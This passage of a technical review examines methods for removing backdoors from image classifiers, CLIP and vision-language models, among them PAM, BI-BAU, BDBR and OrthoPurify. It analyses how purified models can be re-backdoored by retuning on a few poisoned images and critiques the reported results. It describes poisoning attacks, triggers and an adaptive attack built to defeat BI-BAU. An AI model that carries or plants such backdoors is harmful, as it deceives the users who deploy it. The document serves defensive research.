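To explain why exact purification resists retuning and the practical methods don't, Min and colleagues compared the models' weights. A network's weights are a list of numbers, so they define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If W₀ is the backdoored model and W₁ the purified one, the points on the straight line between them are

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁, with t from 0 to 1

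Each point is a complete network that the researchers can test. At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values before and after removal. Min and colleagues measured the ASR along this line, which they call the backdoor-connected path.

With the practical methods, the backdoor returned early as the purified model was mixed with more of the backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) had typically risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model made up half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR was no more than 2% at that point, and the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Clean accuracy hardly changed across the mixtures for any of the methods.

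Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary removal leaves the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, at a point where the trigger has only just stopped working. For example, in a toy model with a single weight w, the trigger adds w to the target class's score, and the attack succeeds whenever w is above 1. The backdoored model has w = 4, and a clean model has w = 0.

| Model | w | w halfway back to the backdoored model | Increase in w that restores the attack |
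|---|---|---|---|
| Removal stops early | 0.9 | 2.45 (attack works) | just over 0.1 |
| Removal continues | −3 | 0.5 (attack fails) | just over 4 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 (attack works) | just over 1 |

All three models have an ASR of zero, yet a tiny change is enough to bring the backdoor back in the first. The second resists reinstatement better than the clean model, even though the first model's response to the trigger is closer to the clean model's. A method could therefore make a backdoor hard to reinstate without making the model resemble a clean one, or vice versa.

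### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to move a model farther along the path, as exact purification does, but without using the real trigger. It trains on images from BTI-DBF, which recreates triggered images from clean ones.

1. Collect a small clean set and a set of recreated triggered images, and give every image its correct label.
2. Start with W as a copy of the backdoored model W₀.
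3. Find the direction from the current model back to the backdoored one, d = W₀ − W.
4. Form a temporary model by moving a fixed distance ρ in that direction: W̃ = W + ρ·d/‖d‖. (This ρ is unrelated to the coefficient above.)
5. Calculate the gradient g of the training loss for the temporary model.
6. Use that gradient to update the current model, W ← W − η·g, where η is the learning rate. Then return to the third step with a new batch of images.

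At the start, W equals W₀, so d is zero and the fourth step would divide by zero. A working version needs to handle this case, for example by using an ordinary update for the first step.

The temporary model distinguishes PAM from ordinary fine-tuning. In the toy model, ordinary removal changes w little once it reaches 0.9, because the attack has stopped working. With ρ = 0.5, PAM calculates the loss at w = 1.4, where the attack still works, so it keeps lowering w. It stops only when w is below 0.5, which leaves a safety margin of at least ρ. FT-SAM also calculates the loss at shifted weights, but it shifts them in whichever direction raises the loss most, whereas PAM always shifts them towards the backdoored model.

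These are the original results, averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other benchmarks. The poisoning rate was 5% except where noted.

| Benchmark and network | Accuracy: backdoored, after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning | ASR after exact purification and retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6%, 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | 92.0%, 92.3% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
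| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1%, 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6%, 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8%, 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1%, 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

This is a very large improvement on the earlier methods, and the models remain too accurate for general collapse to explain it. The paper's summary is a little too favourable. It gives an average ASR after retuning below 4.5% on all three benchmarks and an accuracy loss of around two points, but on Tiny ImageNet the ASR was 7.5% and the loss was nearly five points. SSBA was the hardest attack there, with an ASR of 14.3% after retuning.

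Min and colleagues also set ρ differently for different attacks on CIFAR-10: 0.5 for the blended pattern and SSBA, and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%, which a defender can check. For the blended pattern, they report these results:

| ρ | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
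|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

At 0.9 the accuracy was 91.99%, so with a limit of 92% the largest acceptable value in this table would be 0.7, which works well. The rule has not yet been shown to work across many attacks.

PAM also depends on how well BTI-DBF recreates the trigger's effect. BTI-DBF did this well enough for every attack in the original tests, but in the 2026 comparison, which covered more attacks, PAM's average ASR was 45.2% after retuning and 30.7% in the query-based test.

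### Does distance along the path cause the resistance?

The first measurements show only a correlation between distance along the path and resistance to retuning. Exact purification went farther and resisted retuning, but it also used the real trigger in training. Those better training images could have erased more of the backdoor, and the greater distance might be a side effect.

The path measurement and the retuning test are also closely related, since both measure how much a purified model's weights have to change before the trigger works again. The path follows a straight line to the backdoored model, while in retuning a few poisoned examples determine the direction. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than agreement between independent measurements would be. Together they describe the weakness of purified models more precisely, but don't fully explain its cause.

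PAM provides stronger evidence because it changes the supposed cause. As ρ grew from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR after retuning fell from 33.3% to 0.3%. Min and colleagues also combined BTI-DBF's recreated images with FT-SAM to test whether any shift of the weights during training would work. After retuning, these models had an ASR between 92% and 100% for all four attacks. For the blended pattern, the ASR was already 42.5% before retuning, so ordinary removal had failed in that case. The other three results suggest that it matters whether the weights shift towards the backdoored model.

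A larger ρ changes the final distance, but it also moves the temporary model closer to the backdoored one, where the recreated triggers have a stronger effect and the gradient contains more information about what to unlearn. PAM may work because this gradient erases more of the backdoor, whether or not distance itself protects the model.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance between a language model's weights before and after unlearning is too crude to explain resistance to relearning, because it measures only the size of the change. It proposes that resistance depends on where the change is concentrated, and that the best updates change the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and leave alone those that matter for everything else. This is consistent with FT-SAM's failure with recreated images, but the paper studies unlearned knowledge, not planted triggers.

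A more direct test of whether distance keeps a backdoor from returning would be to move a purified model farther from the backdoored one without training it further on triggered images. If the model then resisted retuning at the same clean accuracy, distance would be the likely cause. If the backdoor returned as easily as before, the extra resistance in PAM would more probably come from what the model unlearns as it moves away.

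## Can unlearning be made thorough enough to prevent reinstatement?

PAM made purified models much harder to retune, but it needs good imitations of the trigger. It gets them from BTI-DBF, which fails on some attacks. Zhu and colleagues derived a condition that unlearning must meet to remove every trace of the backdoor. They designed BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) to meet it using only clean images.

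### What complete unlearning requires

The theory comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Most researchers try to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues want to cause it for the backdoor while preventing it for ordinary classification.

They treat a purified model as the product of three tasks in a row: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the network's weights after each task. Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the never-poisoned one:

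f(x; θ_u) = f(x; θ_c) for every clean or triggered image x

To turn this into a condition on the weights, they assume that a change in the weights from θ to θ′ affects the outputs linearly:

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) + g(x)·(θ′ − θ)

Here g(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The assumption comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose g(x) hardly changes during training. Complete unlearning then requires

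g(x)·[(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)] = 0

The first difference is the change that unlearning makes to the weights, and the second is the change that planting the backdoor made. For a clean image, Zhu and colleagues assume that planting the backdoor left the output alone. Unlearning must then leave it alone too, so its weight change has to be at right angles to g(x). For a triggered image, the effects of the two changes have to cancel. They do so if unlearning exactly reverses the planting:

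θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c)

Unlearning should therefore push the weights directly against the backdoor's direction, and at right angles to the direction that the clean task needs.

Zhu and colleagues call exact reversal of the backdoor's weight changes a necessary condition, but their proof only shows that it is sufficient. Suppose a network has three weights, and only the second affects triggered images. Planting the backdoor moved the weights from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Exact reversal restores (1, 0, 0), but (1, 0, 5) gives the same outputs if the third weight doesn't affect clean images either. A real network has millions of weights, so it has many such alternatives.

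The condition also assumes that the clean and backdoor tasks are orthogonal, which isn't true of every attack. The assumed order of the tasks is also idealised, because networks trained on poisoned data usually learn the backdoor first, within a few epochs. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the order matters by training CIFAR-10 models on the two tasks in either order, with a few images from the other task mixed into each stage. The models ended up with similar accuracy and ASR. But they used the BadNets attack, which isn't among those where they expect the two tasks to overlap.

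Matching outputs would prevent reinstatement under the linear approximation, but it does not in general. Under the approximation, two models with the same g(x) and the same scores on the retuning images receive the same weight updates, so their outputs remain equal during retuning. In a real network, g(x) depends on the current weights, and one of the two models may relearn the trigger much faster than the other. Retuning is a useful test because of this difference, which the theory leaves out, so support for BI-BAU has to come from experiments.

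### Choosing the adversarial examples

A second proposition describes the images the defender should train on. If "aeroplane" is the target class, the never-poisoned model should still classify a perturbed frog image as a frog, while the backdoored model should classify it as an aeroplane. A frog image containing the real trigger meets both conditions. An ordinary adversarial example may meet neither, for instance if both models classify it as a truck.

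The defender has the backdoored model but not the clean model, which was never poisoned. Zhu and colleagues compare this to blind inversion, which means reconstructing a hidden source without fully knowing the process that produced the measurements, as when sharpening a photograph without knowing how it was blurred. Expectation-maximisation, a standard approach, alternates between estimating the source with the process held fixed and improving the estimate of the process with the source held fixed. In BI-BAU, the hidden sources are the adversarial examples and the unknown process is the clean model. The model under repair serves as the estimate of the clean model.

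Let f_b be a frozen copy of the backdoored model and f the model under repair. In each round, the defender does the following:

1. For each clean image x with label y, search for a perturbed image x̃ that makes ℓ(f_b(x̃), y) − λ₁·K + λ₂·A as large as possible.
2. Keep the perturbed images fixed and update the weights of f to lower its loss on both x and x̃, with the correct label y for each, plus two penalties on the weights.
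3. Return to the first step with the updated f.

The first step, which in theory estimates a probability distribution over adversarial examples, is in practice a 20-step gradient search that can change each pixel by up to 25 of its 255 levels.

The first term of the search objective rewards images that f_b misclassifies. This untargeted version doesn't require knowing the target class. A defender who knows the target class t can instead use −ℓ(f_b(x̃), t), which rewards images that f_b assigns to t.

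The term K keeps the perturbed image recognisable to f:

K = α·KL(f(x̃) ‖ f_b(x)) + (1 − α)·ℓ(f(x̃), y), with α = 0.2

KL measures how much two lists of class probabilities differ. K is small if f gives the perturbed image its correct label and roughly the same probabilities that f_b gave the original image.

The term A steers the perturbation towards the backdoor:

A = (z(x̃) − z(x))·(w_b − w) − cos(β + k·90°)

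Here z(x) denotes the features entering the last layer, and w_b and w are the last-layer weights of f_b and f. The first part rewards a change in the features in the direction of the difference between the two models' weights. Zhu and colleagues use features because the last layer is linear, so the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is z(x). This step is exact and doesn't need the linear approximation, but it applies only to the last layer. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the weights of ten classes into a single direction.

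In the second part, β is the angle between the change in the features and the original features. The best-scoring angle is 180° − k·90°, where k is a setting. With k = 1, the best change is at right angles to the original features, so it leaves them intact. With k = 0.2, the best angle is 162°, so the change mostly cancels the frog's features.

SAU uses shared adversarial examples, which still fool both the backdoored and the repaired model, whereas BI-BAU favours images that only the backdoored model misclassifies. This may be why BI-BAU keeps unlearning the backdoor after the trigger has stopped working, when SAU has little left to unlearn.

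The first round is the weak point. If the repair starts from the backdoored weights, f and f_b are identical, so no image can be classified as a frog by one and an aeroplane by the other. Most of K then cancels four fifths of the first term of the search. The examples should improve as the two models separate, but nothing guarantees that the estimate will end up close to the true clean model.

### Updating the weights

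The two penalties in the second step control which weights move. Both compare the current weights θ with the backdoored weights θ_b:

C = (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_clean (θ_b − θ)

D = 1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_adv (θ_b − θ)]

F_clean and F_adv are Fisher information matrices. They measure how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's predictions on clean images and on the adversarial examples, respectively. C grows when the defender changes weights that matter for clean images. This is an established remedy for catastrophic forgetting, called elastic weight consolidation. D instead shrinks as the weights that matter for the adversarial examples move away from their backdoored values.

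Suppose a network has two weights. The first has an importance of 10 for clean images and 0 for adversarial examples, and the second has an importance of 0.1 for clean images and 10 for adversarial examples.

| Change from the backdoored weights | C | D | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First weight moves by 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Second weight moves by 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.286 | 0.311 |

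Moving the second weight lowers the total penalty and moving the first raises it, so training mainly changes the second weight, which the backdoor relies on. Both penalties depend on squared distances, so a move of −0.5 gives the same penalty as a move of +0.5. The ordinary loss on the adversarial examples has to determine which direction is correct.

Like PAM, D rewards distance from the backdoored model, but only in selected weights, which is the kind of change *Distance Is Not Enough* recommends.

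### The comparison under retuning

Zhu and colleagues purified ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 with seven methods, then ran the retuning test and the query-based test on each. They used the eight attacks from their main comparison plus Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The table gives averages in per cent. "Real triggers" is the idealised removal in which the defender fine-tunes on real triggered images with correct labels.

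| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR after removal | ASR after retuning | ASR in the query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | | |
| Real triggers | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| RNP | 84.6 | 27.2 | 53.0 | 44.8 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU, targeted | 83.6 | 4.0 | 16.7 | 6.5 |
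| BI-BAU, untargeted | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

SAU and BI-BAU reduce accuracy by about the same amount, and both look fairly successful before retuning. After retuning, the trigger works on more than three quarters of images for SAU and one eighth for untargeted BI-BAU. An overall decline in model performance can't explain the difference, because the two sets of models classify clean images about equally well.

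BI-BAU doesn't achieve complete unlearning by Zhu and colleagues' definition. The purified models make about 600 more mistakes on 10,000 clean images than the backdoored models, so their outputs can't match those of a good clean model. On triggered images, the study reports only the ASR, which doesn't show whether the purified model gives the same answer as the clean model.

The averages conceal large differences between attacks. These are the ASRs after retuning, in per cent:

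| Attack | Real triggers | SAU | PAM | BI-BAU, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 3.6 |
| Blended | 0.0 | 45.2 | 20.0 | 4.3 |
| WaNet | 0.1 | 96.1 | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| Refool | 70.8 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 11.6 |
| Input-dependent | 0.8 | 68.5 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| SSBA | 26.1 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| SIG | 0.0 | 88.1 | 69.6 | 33.8 |
| Narcissus | 2.6 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 20.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 4.9 |
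| Adap-Patch | 0.0 | 53.9 | 45.6 | 19.0 |

BI-BAU has a lower ASR than PAM for every attack except SSBA. It performs worst against the two clean-label attacks and Adap-Patch. After removal, SIG's ASR was only 0.5%, but two poisoned images raised it to 33.8%.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' other results differ sharply from those of Min and colleagues. After retuning, the ASR of ANP's BadNets model returned to 100% in Min and colleagues' test but reached only 3.6% here. PAM did much worse here than in its own paper, where the average ASR after retuning was 4.6% on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained different models and may also have retuned them differently. Zhu and colleagues write that they mixed the poisoned images with clean ones amounting to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images. Min and colleagues used about 1,000 images in all, or 2%. The 0.02% could be a mistake for a fraction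 of 0.02, which is also 2%. If it is correct, poisoned images made up as much as a third of the retuning set, which would make it a different kind of test.

Zhu and colleagues write that clean models strongly resisted the same retuning, but their tables include no results for a clean model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) illustrates how much this control can matter. It tested backdoors in adapters, small sets of weights that people add to a language model to customise it. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the ASR was 100% for a purified adapter and 0% for a never-poisoned model. After two epochs, it was 100% for both, so testing only then would have missed the difference.

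### Why Refool returns after the ideal treatment

Unlearning with the real triggers reduced Refool's attack success rate (ASR) to 2.6%, but retuning on two poisoned images raised it to 70.8%. This is surprising because the same treatment left the ASR of most other backdoors close to zero.

Refool is known to be persistent. In *Reflection Backdoor*, its ASR was still above 60% after 15 epochs of fine-tuning on clean images, while SIG's fell from 73% to 25% after four. The network may keep features that respond to reflections even after learning to ignore them, because reflections look like ordinary image content. Or two reflected images may be enough to quickly teach this backdoor to almost any model. Retuning a never-poisoned model would distinguish these explanations. BI-BAU's 11.6% shows that at least some accurate models can resist the same two images.

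The failure also seems to be specific to this model. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the idealised removal on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, Refool's ASR after retuning was 0.1% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, the blended pattern's ASR recovered to 42.3% instead, while every other backdoor stayed near zero. Training on the real trigger evidently doesn't give a reliable upper limit on what removal can achieve.

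Zhu and colleagues describe BI-BAU as close to the ideal because its average after retuning is 12.5%, compared with 10.0% for the real triggers. But Refool alone contributes seven of the ten points in the real-trigger average. Without it, the averages are 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for the real triggers, which widens the gap from 2.5 points to 9.3. BI-BAU is still much better than the other practical methods.

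### Other networks and benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They added a linear classification layer to CLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned the whole model for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives percentages averaged over ten attacks, or nine for GTSRB.

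| Benchmark and network | Version | Accuracy: backdoored, purified | ASR after removal | ASR after retuning | ASR in the query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Untargeted | 95.2, 87.1 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Targeted | 95.2, 89.5 | 2.9 | 18.5 | 5.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 47.8, 36.3 | 4.4 | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Targeted | 47.8, 33.7 | 5.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
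| GTSRB, VGG19 | Untargeted | 96.8, 92.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | Targeted | 96.8, 92.3 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 9.0 |

On the vision transformer, the averages stayed fairly low, but BadNets, the simplest attack, returned to 55.0% with the untargeted version. With the targeted version, BadNets returned to only 0.8%, but the input-dependent trigger returned to 47.7%. The loss of accuracy also varied widely. For the blended pattern, the untargeted version reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 73.0%. Zhu and colleagues report no other removal method on this network, so the results don't show whether BI-BAU keeps its advantage there.

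Tiny ImageNet was harder. The untargeted version lost almost a quarter of the model's accuracy, and retuning restored SIG to 96.7% and Narcissus to 66.7%. PAM's average after retuning was worse, at 64.6%, but the untargeted version still didn't remove SIG in the demanding sense, because retuning revived it so easily. The targeted version did better on average, although SIG still returned to 65.9%.

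Among the practical methods, the untargeted version had by far the lowest average ASR on GTSRB after retuning. PAM was better on the other measures, with an ASR of 0.0% both after removal and in the query-based test, and an accuracy of 94.2%. But retuning raised its average ASR to 31.9%.

The untargeted version did better than the targeted one on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on GTSRB, even though knowing the target class should make the search easier. With the blended pattern on GTSRB, the targeted version left an ASR of 44.0%, compared with 0.2% for the untargeted one. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why.

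Several entries in the tables look like copying errors. In the main retuning comparison, the targeted version of BI-BAU has the same accuracy (77.22%) and ASR (1.60%) for SIG and Narcissus before retuning, but different results afterwards. An earlier comparison gives an ASR of 15.1% for Narcissus. If that is right, the targeted version's average ASR would be 5.3% instead of 4.0%. On GTSRB, RNP has the same four figures for BadNets and Adap-Patch. Neither repetition affects the untargeted version of BI-BAU, whose averages on CIFAR-10 agree with the individual results.

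### Which parts of the method do the work

To find out what makes BI-BAU resistant, Zhu and colleagues removed parts of it. They started from plain adversarial training and added the terms in two pairs. K and C preserve clean accuracy, while A and D target the backdoor. These are averages over BadNets, Refool, the input-dependent trigger and SSBA on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR after removal | ASR after retuning | ASR in the query-based test |
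|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1 | 5.3 | 65.7 | 32.8 |
| With K and C | 87.1 | 10.2 | 74.6 | 41.0 |
| With A and D | 80.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| With all four (BI-BAU) | 84.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

A and D provide nearly all of the resistance but lower accuracy by about four points, most of which K and C recover. Before retuning, the difference in attack success rate between plain adversarial training and BI-BAU looks minor, at less than four points.

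Because Zhu and colleagues added the terms in pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of A, which makes the adversarial examples more like the trigger, from that of D, which moves selected weights away from the backdoored model. The same ambiguity arises with PAM. Removing only D would show whether moving the weights adds anything once the examples are good enough. The experiment also leaves out SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks, the backdoors the method was meant to handle better than its predecessors.

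Measurements inside the purified models don't settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues transformed the Backdoor Existence Coefficient so that a clean model, whose raw value is 0, scores about 0.12. Across seven attacks, BI-BAU's models score between 0.01 and 0.19, and SAU's between 0.04 and 0.18. By this measure, both methods produce models whose activations differ from the backdoored model's about as much as a clean model's do, even though SAU's models relapse far more easily.

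### Settings that depend on the attack

BI-BAU's results come with a serious qualification: Zhu and colleagues chose its settings according to the attack.

| Attacks | k | Weight of C | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attacks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| Refool | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| SIG, Narcissus, Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The settings for the harder attacks preserve less of the image's own features during the search, make the penalty that protects clean accuracy a hundred times weaker, and use a learning rate five times higher. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which settings to choose. When Zhu and colleagues varied k for several attacks, higher values improved accuracy but tended to raise the ASR both before and after reinstatement, most clearly for attacks like Narcissus and Adap-Blend.

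Always using the strongest settings might protect against all ten attacks, but it would probably reduce accuracy more on the easy ones. Zhu and colleagues don't report averages for a single set of settings, so the 12.5% after retuning is what BI-BAU can achieve when someone has already identified the type of attack. PAM has a similar problem with its setting ρ.

### Running time and an attack designed against BI-BAU

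BI-BAU requires modestly more computation than standard training. For 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for standard training. With the vision transformer, the times were 947 and 578 seconds. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were the slowest methods compared because they have to reconstruct triggers. CLP took about two seconds but had the highest average ASR in the main comparison.

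Zhu and colleagues then designed an attack on BI-BAU's main assumption, that the clean and backdoor tasks are separable. To make the tasks overlap, the attacker adds a loss term during training that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of real target-class images. The last layer then receives similar features for a triggered frog and a real aeroplane. The attacker has to control training to add this term, since poisoned data alone can't change the loss. Zhu and colleagues combined the term with Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

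| Attack | Accuracy: backdoored, purified | ASR: backdoored, purified | ASR after retuning | ASR in the query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Adap-Blend | 92.5%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Enhanced Adap-Patch | 92.3%, 74.8% | 92.2%, 9.6% | 8.8% | 7.8% |

BI-BAU suppressed both backdoors, and they largely stayed suppressed. But accuracy fell by an average of 17.6 points, so the purified models misclassified a quarter of ordinary images. (The original table gives the backdoored models an average accuracy of 94.16% and an average ASR of 98.30%, which doesn't fit its own entries. The correct averages are 92.36% and 86.80%, and the wrong ones are identical to the figures for WaNet on the vision transformer.)

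Zhu and colleagues call the loss moderate and accept it in exchange for robust removal. But for many uses, a model whose error rate has risen from about 8% to 25% is no longer worth deploying. Even if the backdoor is gone, the defender has lost most of the benefit of downloading the model. Zhu and colleagues also concede that an attacker who makes the two tasks overlap even more might defeat the method.

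### Sending the trigger to a class that disappears

*Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a different method, BDBR, which is meant to resist re-injection. According to the abstract, two weaknesses of ordinary unlearning make re-injection possible. One is a residual shortcut, meaning the network still has a path from the trigger to a label. The other is "label transferability", which seems to mean that an attacker can easily redirect that path to the label they want.

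BDBR therefore gives the path a new end point and then removes it:

1. Add an extra output, the shadow class, to the classifier.
2. Train the model to assign poisoned examples to the shadow class, which separates them from all the real classes.
3. Prune the shadow class, so that the path from the trigger no longer leads to any label.

The last step needs care because the model still has to give a triggered image some label. Suppose a triggered image of a frog has these invented scores at each stage, where pruning means only deleting the extra output.

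| Stage | Aeroplane (target) | Frog | Shadow class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 8 | 3 | | Aeroplane |
| After brief training on the shadow class | 5 | 3 | 9 | Shadow class |
| After deleting the shadow class | 5 | 3 | | Aeroplane |
| After longer training and deletion | 1 | 3 | | Frog |

In the third row, the backdoor returns without any attack because the training raised the shadow score but never pushed "aeroplane" below "frog". At first, the usual loss lowers almost only the "aeroplane" score, because it lowers each wrong class's score at a rate equal to that class's current probability. This effect fades once the shadow class dominates. A safe version would have to continue until the target class has lost its lead among the real classes, or prune both the output and the internal features that recognise the trigger. The abstract doesn't specify which kind of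 pruning BDBR uses.

*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu et al., 2025) uses a similar extra class but doesn't describe removing it. The method splits a poisoned training set into clean and poisoned parts using several backdoored models and a benign one, then trains a model to assign the poisoned part to a "trap class". Triggered inputs then receive the trap label instead of the attacker's. Keeping the class helps the defender, because any input assigned to it is probably suspicious. But it also leaves the path from the trigger to an output, which BDBR is supposed to cut.

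The BDBR abstract claims the best results among current defences on benchmark datasets, particularly against re-injection, but gives no figures. It therefore can't be used to compare BDBR with BI-BAU or to judge how much accuracy BDBR loses. A convincing test would be to retune a BDBR model and a never-poisoned model on the same few poisoned examples. If pruning really removes the old path, the purified model should learn the trigger about as slowly as the never-poisoned one.

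## Does the approach work on vision-language and language models?

The removal methods for image classifiers search for small changes to pixels that push an image out of its class. Language models have no pixels or classes. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nothing lies halfway between one token and another, so a search can't introduce a word gradually, as it can a white square in an image. Trying every phrase is also infeasible. Llama 2, a model family common in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁴ triggers of twelve tokens.

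The output also differs. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the attacker may want a fixed phrase, insecure code, or obedience to any harmful request. Researchers still report an attack success rate (ASR), but they must first decide which answers count as successes.

Defenders get around the first problem by working inside the model. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change by small amounts. The model scores every token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one, so a kind of decision boundary exists where two tokens tie for the highest score. But an answer is a long series of such choices, and countless different answers are equally harmful, so no single boundary separates good answers from bad ones the way one separates frogs from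 aeroplanes.

### CLIP still has classes

CLIP is the easiest case. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of features. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the class whose caption has the most similar features:

F(x) = argmaxₖ cos(z(x), z(Tₖ))

Here z(x) and z(Tₖ) are the features of the image and of the caption for class k. This classifier has decision boundaries in the original sense, but they move when the user rewrites the captions.

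BI-BAU needs few changes because the images still consist of pixels. Zhu and colleagues replace the classification loss with CLIP's training loss, which is low when each image matches its caption better than the other captions in the batch. The search for perturbations also tries to preserve the pattern of similarities between all the images and captions in a batch, rather than class probabilities. The defender then updates only the image encoder.

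As printed, the search objective rewards a perturbed image for matching its caption better. That makes sense only if the caption describes the target class. If the target is unknown, the sign would have to be reversed, as in the version for ordinary classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to plant two backdoors in CLIP: BadNets and BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. They purified the models with 50,000 captioned images and compared BI-BAU with CleanCLIP, a removal method made for CLIP. CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.12%. It weakened BadNets at first, but retuning on a few poisoned examples brought the ASR back up to 42.70%.

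For BI-BAU, they report a consistently low ASR against both attacks, before and after retuning, and call the loss of clean accuracy marginal. The CIFAR-10 classifier they built on the same image encoder lost more, at 6 to 8 points. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and the defender had 20 times as many clean examples for CLIP as for CIFAR-10.

The result extends adversarial unlearning to CLIP, a model that users download. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how far clean or triggered images lie from CLIP's boundaries, so the result does not extend the distance measurements from *Burn*.

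### Removing directions from the weights

Larger vision-language models write captions and answer questions about images. In models such as LLaVA, an image encoder computes features, a small network called an adapter translates them into embeddings, and a language model writes the answer. Users often customise such a model by fine-tuning only the adapter, and an attacker who does the fine-tuning for them can plant a backdoor.

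Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors of this kind with 3,000 training examples, usually 10% of them poisoned. The trigger in the image made the model write "you have been hacked lol". Their removal method, OrthoPurify, does not perturb images or activations. It looks for the backdoor in the weights:

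1. Subtract the adapter's pretrained weights, which are usually public, from the suspect weights. The difference ΔW is everything that fine-tuning changed.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained adapter for a few steps on 64 clean examples and compute the same difference. This shows roughly which way honest fine-tuning would have gone.
3. Find the ten main directions of each difference with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength.
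4. Measure the angles between the two sets of directions. A direction in the suspect update that is more than 50° from the clean ones counts as hijacked.
5. Remove the hijacked directions, which form the columns of a matrix D, from the suspect weights W: W_pur = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

Suppose a layer turns three input numbers into two outputs, and fine-tuning changed its weights by

ΔW = [2 0 0; 0 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This update involves the first and third inputs. If clean fine-tuning would have involved the first and second, the angles are 0° and 90°, so the third input is the hijacked direction. The last step sets the 1 to zero. The layer then responds to the third input as it did before fine-tuning, and keeps what it learned about the first.

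In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions and found the same pattern for all six attacks they tried, with most directions within 30° of the clean ones and one more than 70° away. Removing the three hijacked directions of a BadNets model cut the ASR from 99.4% to 0%, but removing three random directions from the same ten left it at an average of 70.7% over five draws.

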